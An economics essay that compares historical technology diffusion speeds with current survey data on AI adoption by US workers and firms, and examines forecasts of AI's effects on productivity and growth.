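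Many of these jobs involve inventing or making the technology, and they tend to stay near the original inventors. The geographic concentration of jobs that only use the technology fell by 3.6 percent a year, compared with 1.4 percent for research, development and production jobs. At those rates, concentration halves in about 19 years for jobs that only use the technology and 50 years for jobs that develop or produce it. The 19-year figure is more relevant to adoption.

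Technologies spread almost as fast between large firms as between cities, but much more slowly between occupations. Their concentration across industries hardly fell. If AI follows this pattern, programmers in every city will use it long before most bakers do.

Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of adoption because employers stop mentioning a technology, such as electric light, once everyone uses it. Kalyani and colleagues therefore left out old technologies, but employers could already be mentioning some of the newer ones less for the same reason.

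### Ten years after launch

Arnon's series for American workplaces come closest to what an AI forecast needs. All four technologies they cover reached 40 to 50 percent of workers in ten years and then slowed sharply, but this similarity depends on how Arnon defines launch and use.

| Technology | Launch | Who counts as a user at work |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | Workers who say they use a computer |
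| Internet | Netscape browser, 1995 | Workers who say they use the internet |
| Cloud computing | Amazon S3 storage service, 2006 | Everyone employed by a firm that uses it |
| Smartphone | iPhone, 2007 | Everyone in an industry where at least 2 percent of job advertisements mention it |

The government's household surveys imply that about 42 percent of workers used a computer in 1991, ten years after the IBM PC appeared. Comin and Mestieri date the personal computer from 1973, which would make the ten-year figure at most a quarter, the share of workers who used a computer in 1984. They date the internet from 1983, so its ten-year figure would be for 1993, before Netscape existed.

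The 1984 figure also suggests that the IBM PC's launch is too late a starting date. A quarter of the workforce is unlikely to have taken up computers in the three years after the launch, and many of these workers must have used larger machines before then.

The 2 percent threshold affects measured adoption just as much for smartphones. Suppose three industries post equal numbers of advertisements, and smartphones appear in 1.5, 3 and 6 percent of them respectively. Arnon's rule gives 67 percent adoption, while a 1 percent threshold would give 100 percent and a 5 percent threshold would give 33 percent. If mentions grow by 15 percent a year, doubling the threshold delays the date at which each industry counts as having adopted smartphones by about five years.

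Arnon chose 2 percent because it made the advertisement data match a 2019 government survey of businesses for technologies that appear in both. The survey has no general question about smartphones, so the smartphone curve has no outside check.

### Converting the record to one measure

If 45 percent of workers use a technology after ten years, its 10-to-90 time still depends on the adoption ceiling and on how many people were already using it at launch. The table is based on logistic curves fitted through 45 percent in year ten under different assumptions.

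| Use at launch (% of ceiling) | 10-to-90 time if the ceiling is all workers | If the ceiling is 60% of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 8 years |
| 5 | 16 years | 11 years |
| 10 | 22 years | 13 years |

The lower ceiling fits Arnon's description better. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so if everyone will eventually use the technology, adoption should not slow sharply when it reaches 40 to 50 percent of workers.

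The next table compares the studies with the individual histories. Figures from the cross-country studies cannot be converted because their data include intensity of use, which has no fixed ceiling and so no 90 percent point.

| Evidence | What it measures | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|
| Griliches | Share of corn land under hybrid seed | A separate value for each state, shorter in Iowa than in Alabama |
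| Comin and Hobijn | Years from invention to first use in a country | Impossible |
| Comin and Mestieri | The same lag, and intensity relative to the West | Impossible |
| Fink and colleagues | The same, with newer technologies | Impossible |
| Kalyani and colleagues | Concentration of jobs in cities | Impossible, though concentration of user jobs halves in about 19 years |
| Arnon | Workers using four technologies | 8 to 22 years |
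| Computers at work, 1984 to 1997 | Workers using a computer | 29 years if the ceiling is 60% of workers, 52 if it is all workers |
| Electric motors | Share of factory power | About 31 years |
| Cash machines | Number of machines | About 24 years |

The two entries for computers overlap, since Arnon's series include computers. They differ because the survey figures begin after a quarter of workers had already adopted computers, and adoption grew slowly from then on. A curve that starts near zero at launch has to rise much faster to reach the same level by year ten.

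### Biases in the record

These studies include almost no failed technologies. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 major technologies from a database of 104, and all four that Arnon studied are among the most successful products of the past fifty years. Kalyani and colleagues narrowed 1.5 million new phrases to 1,899, which they grouped into 1,286 technologies. Failed technologies presumably spread slowly or stopped spreading early, so the averages overstate how fast a typical invention spreads.

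Leaving out failed technologies probably biases the estimated adoption ceiling more than the estimated speed. Kalyani and colleagues found that technologies company executives often discussed with investors spread across cities at about the same rate as technologies they rarely mentioned. But even the less prominent technologies had passed the patent test, so the comparison is weak evidence about outright failures. A forecaster who expects a quarter of AI's workplace uses to fail should lower the ceiling by the share of work those failed uses would have covered, but need not assume that the successful uses will spread more slowly.

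Researchers also choose starting dates after they know which products succeeded. Starting from the IBM PC or Netscape leaves out the slow years before it and makes adoption look faster. An earlier date makes it look slower. Kalyani and colleagues put the emergence of machine learning in 1994, while Arnon dates generative AI from 2022. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and find a lag of 37 years, although manufacturers were selling electric cars around 1900. The lag puts the start of adoption in 2010, also the first year of their data.

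Comparisons also often mix homes and workplaces. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares employees' use of AI at work with the spread of electricity to farm households, which took more than 30 years, and of personal computers to most American homes, which took 20. AI's lead is smaller when compared with computer use at work, which reached half of American workers 16 years after the IBM PC's launch. Households also had to buy their own computers, and farms had to wait for power lines.

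The evidence suggests a 10-to-90 time of roughly 10 to 30 years (κ of about 0.44 to 0.15) for workplace technologies that succeeded in rich countries. The slow end is better documented because it comes from motors, cash machines and computers, which firms had to buy and install. The fast end depends on an assumption about use at launch, but it is the better guide to software that runs on equipment firms already own. These estimates count anyone who uses a technology at all, and the share of work done with it usually rises more slowly.

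The 15-year path in Levy Yeyati's model and the 19-year modest scenario from Korinek and colleagues are both inside this range. Korinek and colleagues' 9-year substantial scenario is just outside it. Their 6-year extreme scenario and Levy Yeyati's 4.4-year fast path are far outside it, so a forecaster who uses either needs evidence from AI itself.

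## How fast AI is spreading

In the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. That autumn, 25 percent of American firms used some form of AI. By workers' own estimates, AI saved about 2 percent of all working hours. Each measure implies a different diffusion speed, so comparing AI with computers or electric motors requires using the same measure for each technology.

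### Workers

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about generative AI since August 2024 in their Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series in the Federal Reserve's public database, FRED, gives the share of workers who use generative AI for their job. That share was 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024, fell to 31.0 percent in the next quarter and reached 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

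If every worker will eventually use generative AI, the rise over the whole period implies a κ of 0.29 and a 10-to-90 time of about 15 years. Use grew faster in the last year, from 35.1 to 45.2 percent of workers, which implies a κ of 0.42 and a 10-to-90 time of about 10 years. If use will instead level off at 60 percent of workers, the last year's growth implies a 10-to-90 time of less than 6 years.

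In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) concluded that Americans had taken up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. They later narrowed the claim, saying that generative AI had spread about as fast as the personal computer at work, and faster only when use at home was included.

AI has since overtaken the computer's pace of adoption at work too. It reached 45 percent of workers three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, while computers took until about 1992, eleven years after the IBM PC. But this comparison overstates AI's lead, because people who used a computer at work in the 1980s probably used it most days. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that only 12 percent of workers used generative AI daily in November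 2025, up from about 9 percent a year earlier.

That rise implies a κ of about 0.31, almost the same as in Levy Yeyati's slow path. Citadel Securities was therefore wrong to call daily use stable, but right that it was not growing nearly as fast as in the fast path.

### Firms

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, puts the share that had at 3.7 percent in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17 percent. At the rate firms had been adopting AI, actual growth of that size would have taken more than a year.

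According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census results, the share under the new question rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. If all firms eventually use AI, this rise implies a κ of 0.50 and a 10-to-90 time of about 9 years.

The bureau then changed the wording again. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" from 19 October, with a reminder that this was previously called AI. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name has not obviously disrupted the series. But *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of firms now don't know whether they use AI, up from 10 to 11 percent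 at the end of 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. If those firms use AI at the same rate as the others, the true share of firms using it is about 29 percent.

AI use varies widely by firm size and industry. Willison's averages for the surveys up to early October are 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21 and 24 percent for each size class below 50 employees. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported use rates of 39.7 percent in the information industry and about 14 percent in retail.

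Other sources give much higher estimates. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payments data from the corporate card provider Ramp and finds that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm.

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms, 69 percent used AI, and 75 percent of executives expected their firm to use it within three years. By this measure, AI has nearly finished spreading from firm to firm, and most of the remaining growth has to come from firms using it for more of their work.

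### Why the surveys disagree

Allen compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI in the Census survey, and 41 percent of workers used generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives, firms employing 78 percent of workers used AI. Allen thinks these figures differ mainly because the first is a share of firms and the other two are shares of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers.

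A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the gap. Weighting Willison's October 2026 rates by the number of firms in each size class gives 23 percent, and weighting them by employees gives 34 percent. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI, the employee-weighted share would be only 68 percent. That is ten points below what the Atlanta survey found almost a year earlier, so the rest of the gap must come from the questions or from who answers them.

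Allen suggests several reasons why the Census and Atlanta figures may differ. Firms may think the Census question covers only serious uses, and so not count a manager who drafts emails with a chatbot. The person who fills in the form may not know whether colleagues use AI. Senior executives may also feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, which would raise the Atlanta figure.

These problems affect the measured level of adoption more than its measured growth. A forecaster can still estimate κ from a survey that repeats the same question, as long as respondents interpret it the same way each time. The level matters more for placing the curve in time. At a κ of 0.50, the gap between 18 and 69 percent equals more than four years of diffusion.

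### How deeply people use it

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues took each worker's ten most important tasks from a government database of occupations and asked which ones the worker performs and which they do with generative AI. More than 20 percent of workers use it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent use it in only one out of six, and no single task reaches 70 percent. The St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), adds that at least half of workers use AI for less than 3 percent of tasks.

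Two workers with the same duties often differ in whether they use AI. Exposure scores can't capture that difference because they give every worker on a task the same score. Depending on which score is used, they explain between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure predicts, possibly because of compliance and data privacy rules. This is a problem for forecasts like Arnon's, which treats office and administrative work as the most exposed.

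AI companies can see how people use their products, but their records don't cover people who don't use them. The records are also hard to match to jobs. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data are classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to occupations employing only 2.4 percent of workers. Editing a legal brief or a research paper is part of a larger task, and the software that sorts the conversations usually doesn't know the user's occupation. Classifications of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Microsoft's data correlate weakly with the survey and with one another, always below 0.4.

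Company data are better than adoption surveys for studying how people's use of AI changes after they adopt it, because the surveys count both a worker who asks AI to check a paragraph and one who hands it a whole report simply as users. Appel and colleagues examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that the share in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27 percent in the winter of 2024–25 to 39 percent in August 2025. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77 percent of uses fell into the paper's automation category, compared with about half in the chat product.

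### Effects so far

The Real-Time Population Survey also asks users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without generative AI. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the answers add up to 1.6 percent of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2 percent in early 2026.

If workers turned all that time into extra output, and labour earns 60 percent of income, total factor productivity (TFP) would be about 1.3 percent higher than without AI. That is about three times the gain implied by Korinek and colleagues' starting values for mid-2026. The increase over the year would add 0.3 percentage points to TFP growth, more than the peak Arnon expects in 2032.

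Official statistics show no such clear gain. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effects on productivity have been small so far. American productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. The paper also finds small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas is more optimistic and interprets an upward revision to the official data in early 2026 as a first sign of gains from AI.

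Firms' reports are closer to the Federal Reserve paper's findings. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89 percent of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. About two thirds of the executives used AI, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Tabarrok compares two rounds of Census questions about AI's effect on employment. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment and 2.6 percent said it had reduced it. Two years later, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent, although several times as many firms were using AI.

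Workers could be overestimating the time they save, or spending it on longer breaks and on polishing their work. Some of the gain may be real but missing from the statistics because firms are still paying to reorganize, as in the productivity J-curve. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives perceived larger gains than their firms' figures showed, and that the gains came mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. A forecast based on labour cost savings would leave out much of this gain.

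AI is also still a small industry, as computers were around 1990. Import AI, a newsletter, cites an estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of GDP.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect this to change. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percentage points a year, which is well within the OECD's range for the United States. Employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

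### Can AI beat the historical range?

Successful workplace technologies in rich countries took roughly 10 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their ceiling. The table converts the AI data to the same measure. The assumed ceiling is 100 percent for workers and firms. For the share of work hours saved, it is 10 percent, which is a guess.

| Measure (United States) | Period | κ | 10-to-90 time (years) |
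|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | November 2025 to October 2026 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Workers using generative AI at all | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 0.42 | 10 |
| Share of work hours saved | First quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | 0.36 | 12 |
| Workers using generative AI daily | November 2024 to November 2025 | 0.31 | 14 |

AI is spreading at the fast end of the range, and slightly faster than the range when measured by firms. Of the four measures, the two closest to the amount of work done with AI show the slowest spread. None is close to the 4.4 years in Levy Yeyati's fast path.

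However, adoption may be speeding up. κ is constant in a logistic curve, but the Census figures, averaged over three surveys at a time, imply that it rose from 0.39 between November 2025 and April 2026 to 0.61 between April and September. The implied rise would be larger if the ceiling were below 100 percent. But the results sometimes change by more than a percentage point between surveys two weeks apart, so a year of data is weak evidence of acceleration. Software suppliers are also adding AI to products that firms already use, which can change a firm's survey answer from "no" to "yes" without any change in how people work.

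There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. Workers use it on devices they already own, by typing or speaking, and most firms rent it, according to a survey by Baslandze and colleagues reported by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. It also gets cheaper quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year.

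Lower prices may matter less than they seem to. Appel and colleagues found that businesses responded only weakly to cost and tended to use Claude most for the more expensive tasks. Missing information was a bigger obstacle. A model can't plan a bakery's deliveries if the customers' preferences exist only in the owner's head. AI agents that do some of the reorganizing can also find missing information in old emails, but people still have to tell them anything that was never written down.

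People also seem to carry their experience with AI from one task to another. Bick and colleagues found that people who have used generative AI for longer use it for more of their tasks, and that workers whose jobs include tasks well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. If learning to use AI is mostly a one-time effort, users should continue to apply it to more of their tasks after the number of users levels off.

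AI's abilities are growing much faster than its use. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A curve that rose that fast would have a κ of about 3, at least six times the κ of any adoption measure in the table. If AI's inability to finish whole projects was holding firms back, adoption should soon speed up sharply.

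Software development, where AI use is deepest, gives a reason for caution. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not keep up either, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A bottleneck could explain the gap. Suppose writing code took 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and design, review and testing took the rest. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and the other steps take as long as before, releases rise by 30 percent. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only 56 percent.

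Teams can reorganize review and testing, and AI can do some of both, so the 30 percent is not a permanent limit. But other industries will have to make similar changes, often with less technical help. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists told the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, the same thing and described AI use as "wide but shallow".

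### The dispute over double-digit growth

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). In September 2026, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argued against the upper part of this range in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but expect those abilities to affect GDP with "long and variable lags", a phrase they borrow from Milton Friedman on monetary policy. They consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. Their claim is only about timing, and they make no forecast for 2080 or 2100.

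In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, GDP rises about two and a half times as much as total factor productivity (TFP) because investment also increases. If the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, peak growth of 10 percent requires AI to add about 3.2 percentage points to TFP growth, and peak growth of 4.5 percent requires about 1 point.

| κ | Long-run TFP gain needed for 4.5% growth in the peak year | For 10% growth |
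|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 13% | 43% |
| 0.50 | 8% | 26% |
| 1.00 | 4% | 13% |

If firms keep adopting AI at the current speed, a single year of 10 percent growth would require a long-run gain almost four times Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent. This supports Moll and Imas, but their own baseline already requires a larger gain than Aghion and Bunel's, so it is far from pessimistic. If AI's potential keeps growing as fast as it has in the past year, high growth would also require less diffusion than the table implies.

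People who expect explosive growth reply that capable AI speeds up the whole process, including its own adoption. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models part of this feedback. In the model, AI takes over tasks in research and production, which raises output and investment in chips and software. This leads to better AI, which takes over more tasks. Davidson's central estimate was about three years from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" allows for up to a year of adapting the work, so the model mostly predicts what AI could do and is less informative about when ordinary firms will use it.

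Adoption can also speed up further adoption. Suppose the diffusion speed κ starts near 0.30 and rises with adoption until it is three times as high at the ceiling, because each new user's AI agents help connect the next system. Adoption then takes about 8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, instead of 15 with a constant κ. Starting from 10 percent, adoption reaches 14 percent after one year with this feedback and 13 percent without it, a gap that a survey could easily miss. After five years, it is 52 percent with feedback and 33 percent without.

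The main objection to the growth that feedback models predict is that bottlenecks would limit it, but optimists have replies to this too. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that some bottleneck models assume new ideas help every task equally, whereas researchers would have strong reasons to work on the tasks holding up the rest. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, use a model in which growth can pass 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated, if the bottlenecks are mild. Both replies are about what happens once firms use AI, so they don't address when firms will start using it.

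AI researchers seem to expect long delays. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but to replace all human labour by 2116. This 69-year lag is longer than the 10-to-90 time of any technology measured in its own units, so it probably reflects how the survey framed its questions as well as researchers' views on diffusion. Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years.

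### Observations that would separate the two views

Higher scores on capability tests won't settle the matter, because Moll and Imas expect them too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider slow timelines if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research. Either would be strong evidence of what AI can do, but very little evidence of how soon a hospital or a bakery will use it. The number of firms that use AI at all is also a weak test, since so many executives say their firms already do.

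Hours saved are more informative. If they grow by another third, as they did in the last measured year, they will reach about 2.9 percent of all work hours in early 2027. If AI is speeding up its own adoption, they should grow noticeably faster, and at twice the speed they would reach about 3.8 percent. A rise in κ over several years, with the Census question unchanged, would also be evidence that AI is speeding up its own adoption.

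Researchers could also compare adoption delays across generations of models, measuring the time from when AI could first do a task until a fifth of the people who do that task used AI for it. If the delay is much shorter for tasks that AI learned in 2026 than for those it learned in 2023, adoption is catching up with ability. If the delays are the same, better models are only adding to the tasks that AI can do but few people use it for.

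If agents can do integration work, they should help most where integration has been hardest. Small firms and clerical workers would start to catch up with large firms and programmers, and the number of software releases would grow at closer to the same rate as the amount of code written. If these gaps persist while agents keep improving, the delay comes from decisions and responsibilities that firms haven't handed over to them.

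GDP growth is a poor guide in the early years. Growth of 5 percent in 2030 would fit both Moll and Imas's baseline and the early part of a feedback path towards 10 percent or more. The two paths would diverge later, but by then the evidence on hours, tasks and releases should already have shown which one firms were on.

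## Who supplies the adoption curves

Few forecasters measure diffusion themselves. Most take an adoption curve, or one point on it, from someone who collected the data for another purpose, and the figure can mean something different in the forecast than it did in the source.

### Records and surveys

Historians supply the slowest curves. Devine published the horsepower of American factories year by year, so anyone can recalculate κ for electric motors. Historians don't make money from how fast or slowly AI spreads, although a striking parallel with the present probably wins them more readers.

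Forecasters often get this history second-hand. The OECD's slides on its 2024 forecast compare the share of firms that used electricity, computers, the internet and AI. According to the source note, the electricity and computer curves come from a 2023 Goldman Sachs report. A reader who wants to check the slow path therefore has to go through that report to reach the historical records.

Statistical offices supply the starting level of adoption. Boston Consulting Group's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note*, which describes its forecast for the United Kingdom, cites a March 2026 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. The survey found that about 35 percent of firms used some kind of AI, but only 8 percent used machine learning to process data. At a κ of 0.30, the gap between these two official figures equals six years of diffusion.

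International comparisons are harder still. Filippucci and colleagues found that the G7 countries' surveys differ in their questions about the purpose of AI, the period they cover, and the sizes and industries of the firms they include. For Britain and Japan, they estimated current adoption from digital infrastructure, skills and the mix of industries, so even these countries' starting levels come from a model. Statistical offices publish their questions and have little stake in the answer, but governments can change the wording, as the American "Super Intelligence" order showed.

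### Four meanings of 23 percent

Forecasters have often reused the 23 percent figure from Svanberg and colleagues' research on computer vision. It is their estimate of the share of pay for vision tasks that would have been cost-effective to automate at the time, and they gave no date for when firms would do so.

Acemoglu needed a ten-year figure for all exposed tasks, including writing and programming. He used the 23 percent and acknowledged that this was "not an innocuous step". Arnon instead treats the 23 percent as the share that firms will eventually automate, and lets that share grow later.

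The OECD's 2024 paper assumed that, on its slow path, 23 percent of firms would use AI after ten years, citing the spread of electricity and the vision study. For its 40 percent path, it cited the vision study's case in which costs fall faster.

The table shows what each reading implies for 100 hours of exposed work, with Acemoglu's other inputs in every row. The top row uses Aghion and Bunel's estimate that about half of exposed work will be worth automating after ten years of cheaper computing.

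| Reading of the 23 percent | Hours done with AI after ten years | TFP gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Worth automating today, rising to 50 percent, with no delay in adoption | 50 | 1.4% |
| Automated within ten years | 23 | 0.66% |
| Automated eventually, with κ at 0.30 and a start at 5 percent of the ceiling | 12 | 0.34% |
| Share of firms after ten years, using AI for all their exposed work | 23 | 0.66% |
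| Share of firms after ten years, using AI for 55 percent of that work | 13 | 0.37% |

The results differ by a factor of four. The vision study best supports a figure above 23 percent for the share worth automating in ten years, because computing keeps getting cheaper. It does not support the assumption that firms act at once, so the top row is probably too high. "Eventually" is the hardest reading to defend because it treats a share calculated at early prices as the long-run share, although Arnon's allowance for growth reduces this problem.

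The OECD takes a share of pay for vision tasks and uses it as a share of firms. The two can match only by accident, so the vision study can't confirm a forecast about firms. Later checks of the forecast also depend on what is measured. The OECD worked from an older, narrower Census Bureau question, and by that measure about 10 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. In the autumn of 2026, 25 percent told the bureau that they used AI, but they were answering a newer, broader question, so the figure doesn't show that adoption has already passed the slow path's level for 2034.

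The 23 percent reached a wider audience through MIT Sloan, the university's business school, which reported Acemoglu's estimate that AI could profitably do only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. He multiplied his 20 percent exposure figure by the 23 percent to get 4.6 percent. The estimate therefore depends on the cost of cameras and image recognition, which a reader of MIT Sloan's sentence would not guess.

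The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab paid for the vision study, and one of the five authors worked at IBM, which sells AI. The main finding, that firms would leave most vision work to people, does little to promote AI sales. The finding that shared services would make more of the work worth automating is more favorable to vendors. The paper publishes its cost formula and sources, so readers can test both findings.

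### A speed chosen by judgement

Some technologies are too new to have a record of adoption. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, estimate how far AI agents will threaten 236 occupations in five American technology regions by 2030. They score each occupation on what AI can do, how much of the job an agent can finish without handing it back to a person, and how widely the region has adopted agents. They assume that adoption follows a logistic curve, and they count a score of 0.35 as moderate risk.

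Gupta and Kumar fitted a logistic curve to nine yearly results from McKinsey's survey of companies, from 2017 to 2025, to find a lower limit for κ. The fit gave a κ of 0.25 and accounts for 70 percent of the variation in the data (R-squared of 0.70). They consider this too slow for agents because the survey covers every kind of machine learning and analytics.

The paper's upper limit for adoption speed, 2.1, comes from a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40 percent of business applications would contain AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent in 2025. The paper uses 0.85 for the San Francisco Bay Area, 0.62 for Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 0.48 for New York, because agents should spread faster than AI in general but more slowly than vendors can add them to software, and regions with more AI patents, investment and employers should lead.

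The two limits correspond to 10-to-90 times of about 18 and 2 years, so they rule out very little. It is still reasonable to expect agents to spread faster than older kinds of AI, and leading regions to be ahead of the average. The upper limit is a forecast of what software will contain, rather than of how people will use it. Gupta and Kumar fitted a third curve to the share of job advertisements on Indeed that mention AI, and got a κ of 0.13. They set it aside because those advertisements measure demand for AI specialists.

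The date of the curve's midpoint matters too. The assumed date for the Bay Area is early 2024, partly because 62 percent of companies in McKinsey's mid-2025 survey were at least experimenting with agents. At a κ of 0.85, adoption goes from 50 to 62 percent in about seven months, which would put the midpoint for the average company in late 2024. Counting only the 23 percent of companies that were scaling agents up would move the midpoint to late 2026.

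Gupta and Kumar test their choice of κ themselves and report that the timing depends heavily on it.

| κ in the Bay Area | 10-to-90 time (years) | Occupations at moderate risk by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 11 | 2.5% | 69.9% |
| 0.85 | 5 | 70.8% | 93.2% |
| 1.20 | 4 | 87.3% | 94.1% |

The order of the regions stays the same in every case, but both values fitted to data fall below the range tested. With the value of 0.25 from the McKinsey survey and everything else unchanged, the highest-scoring occupation would reach only about 0.31 in 2027, so no occupation would be at moderate risk.

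Still, readers can work this out only because the paper publishes its parameters. It also reports that its scores did not predict which occupations lost jobs between 2023 and 2024, and the two researchers commit to publishing the next comparison whatever the result. Gupta works at the software company BigCommerce, but the research was independent and both researchers declare no competing interests.

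### What a bank, a modelling firm and a consultancy disclose

Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would start to measurably affect American GDP in 2027 and add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034. Its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani point out that the productivity booms from electric motors and personal computers came more than a decade after their invention, once about half of the affected businesses had adopted them.

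The rule of half fits the records of motors and office computers fairly well, but those are only two cases, and the date it gives for AI depends on who counts as an adopter. At the Census measure's recent κ of 0.50, adoption among American firms would rise from 25 to 50 percent in a little over two years, reaching half in early 2029. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, adoption had passed half by the beginning of 2026. Counting only "affected" businesses would also make the Census date earlier.

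Goldman Sachs does not publish the adoption curve behind its dates. It estimates that AI could raise US productivity growth by 1.5 points a year if adoption is widespread over ten years, but gives three reasons for its much smaller figure of 0.4: adoption may take longer, existing forecasts already include some technological progress, and underlying productivity growth is slowing. If slower adoption alone explained the reduction and 2034 were close to the peak, the 10-to-90 time would have to be about 41 years. The other two reasons must therefore account for much of the reduction, but Goldman Sachs does not publish how much.

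A bank has an incentive to be optimistic, because it can earn fees when AI companies raise money, but also to be accurate, because clients who trade on its research lose money if it is wrong. Briggs and Kodnani call their own adoption timeline "relatively cautious". A trading firm such as Citadel Securities also has mixed incentives, since it can profit from rising or falling markets, depending on what it holds.

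Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, sells access to a model of the world economy. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) describes the model's central scenario, in which AI adoption follows an S-curve and reaches 80 percent of possible uses in most advanced economies by 2040. In this scenario, American productivity rises by about 3.5 percent over the next decade and 4.5 percent in the long run.

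They don't publish κ, the starting level or the ceiling, but the published results narrow them down. If adoption is at 5 to 10 percent of possible uses in 2026 and the ceiling is 100 percent, reaching 80 percent by 2040 requires a 10-to-90 time of 14 to 17 years. If the gain rises in proportion to adoption, only slightly more than half of the long-run gain would arrive within ten years on those curves, but the ten-year gain of 3.5 is 78 percent of the long-run 4.5. A ceiling of about 85 percent and a 10-to-90 time of 11 to 13 years fit better. Subscribers can look up the actual values and change them.

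The company also sells alternatives to its central case. World growth in the 2030s averages 2.4 percent a year in the central case, close to 3 percent in the "Breakthrough" scenario, where adoption is faster, and about 2.2 percent in "Disappointment". According to Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI*, GDP in the G7 could be 8 percent higher by 2060 under "Breakthrough" and 4 percent lower under "Disappointment". Because the company sells a tool for comparing futures, it gains more from clients' uncertainty than from any particular speed. "Disappointment" changes the speed of adoption, its final level and its benefits together, so readers can't tell from the public figures how much of the effect comes from speed.

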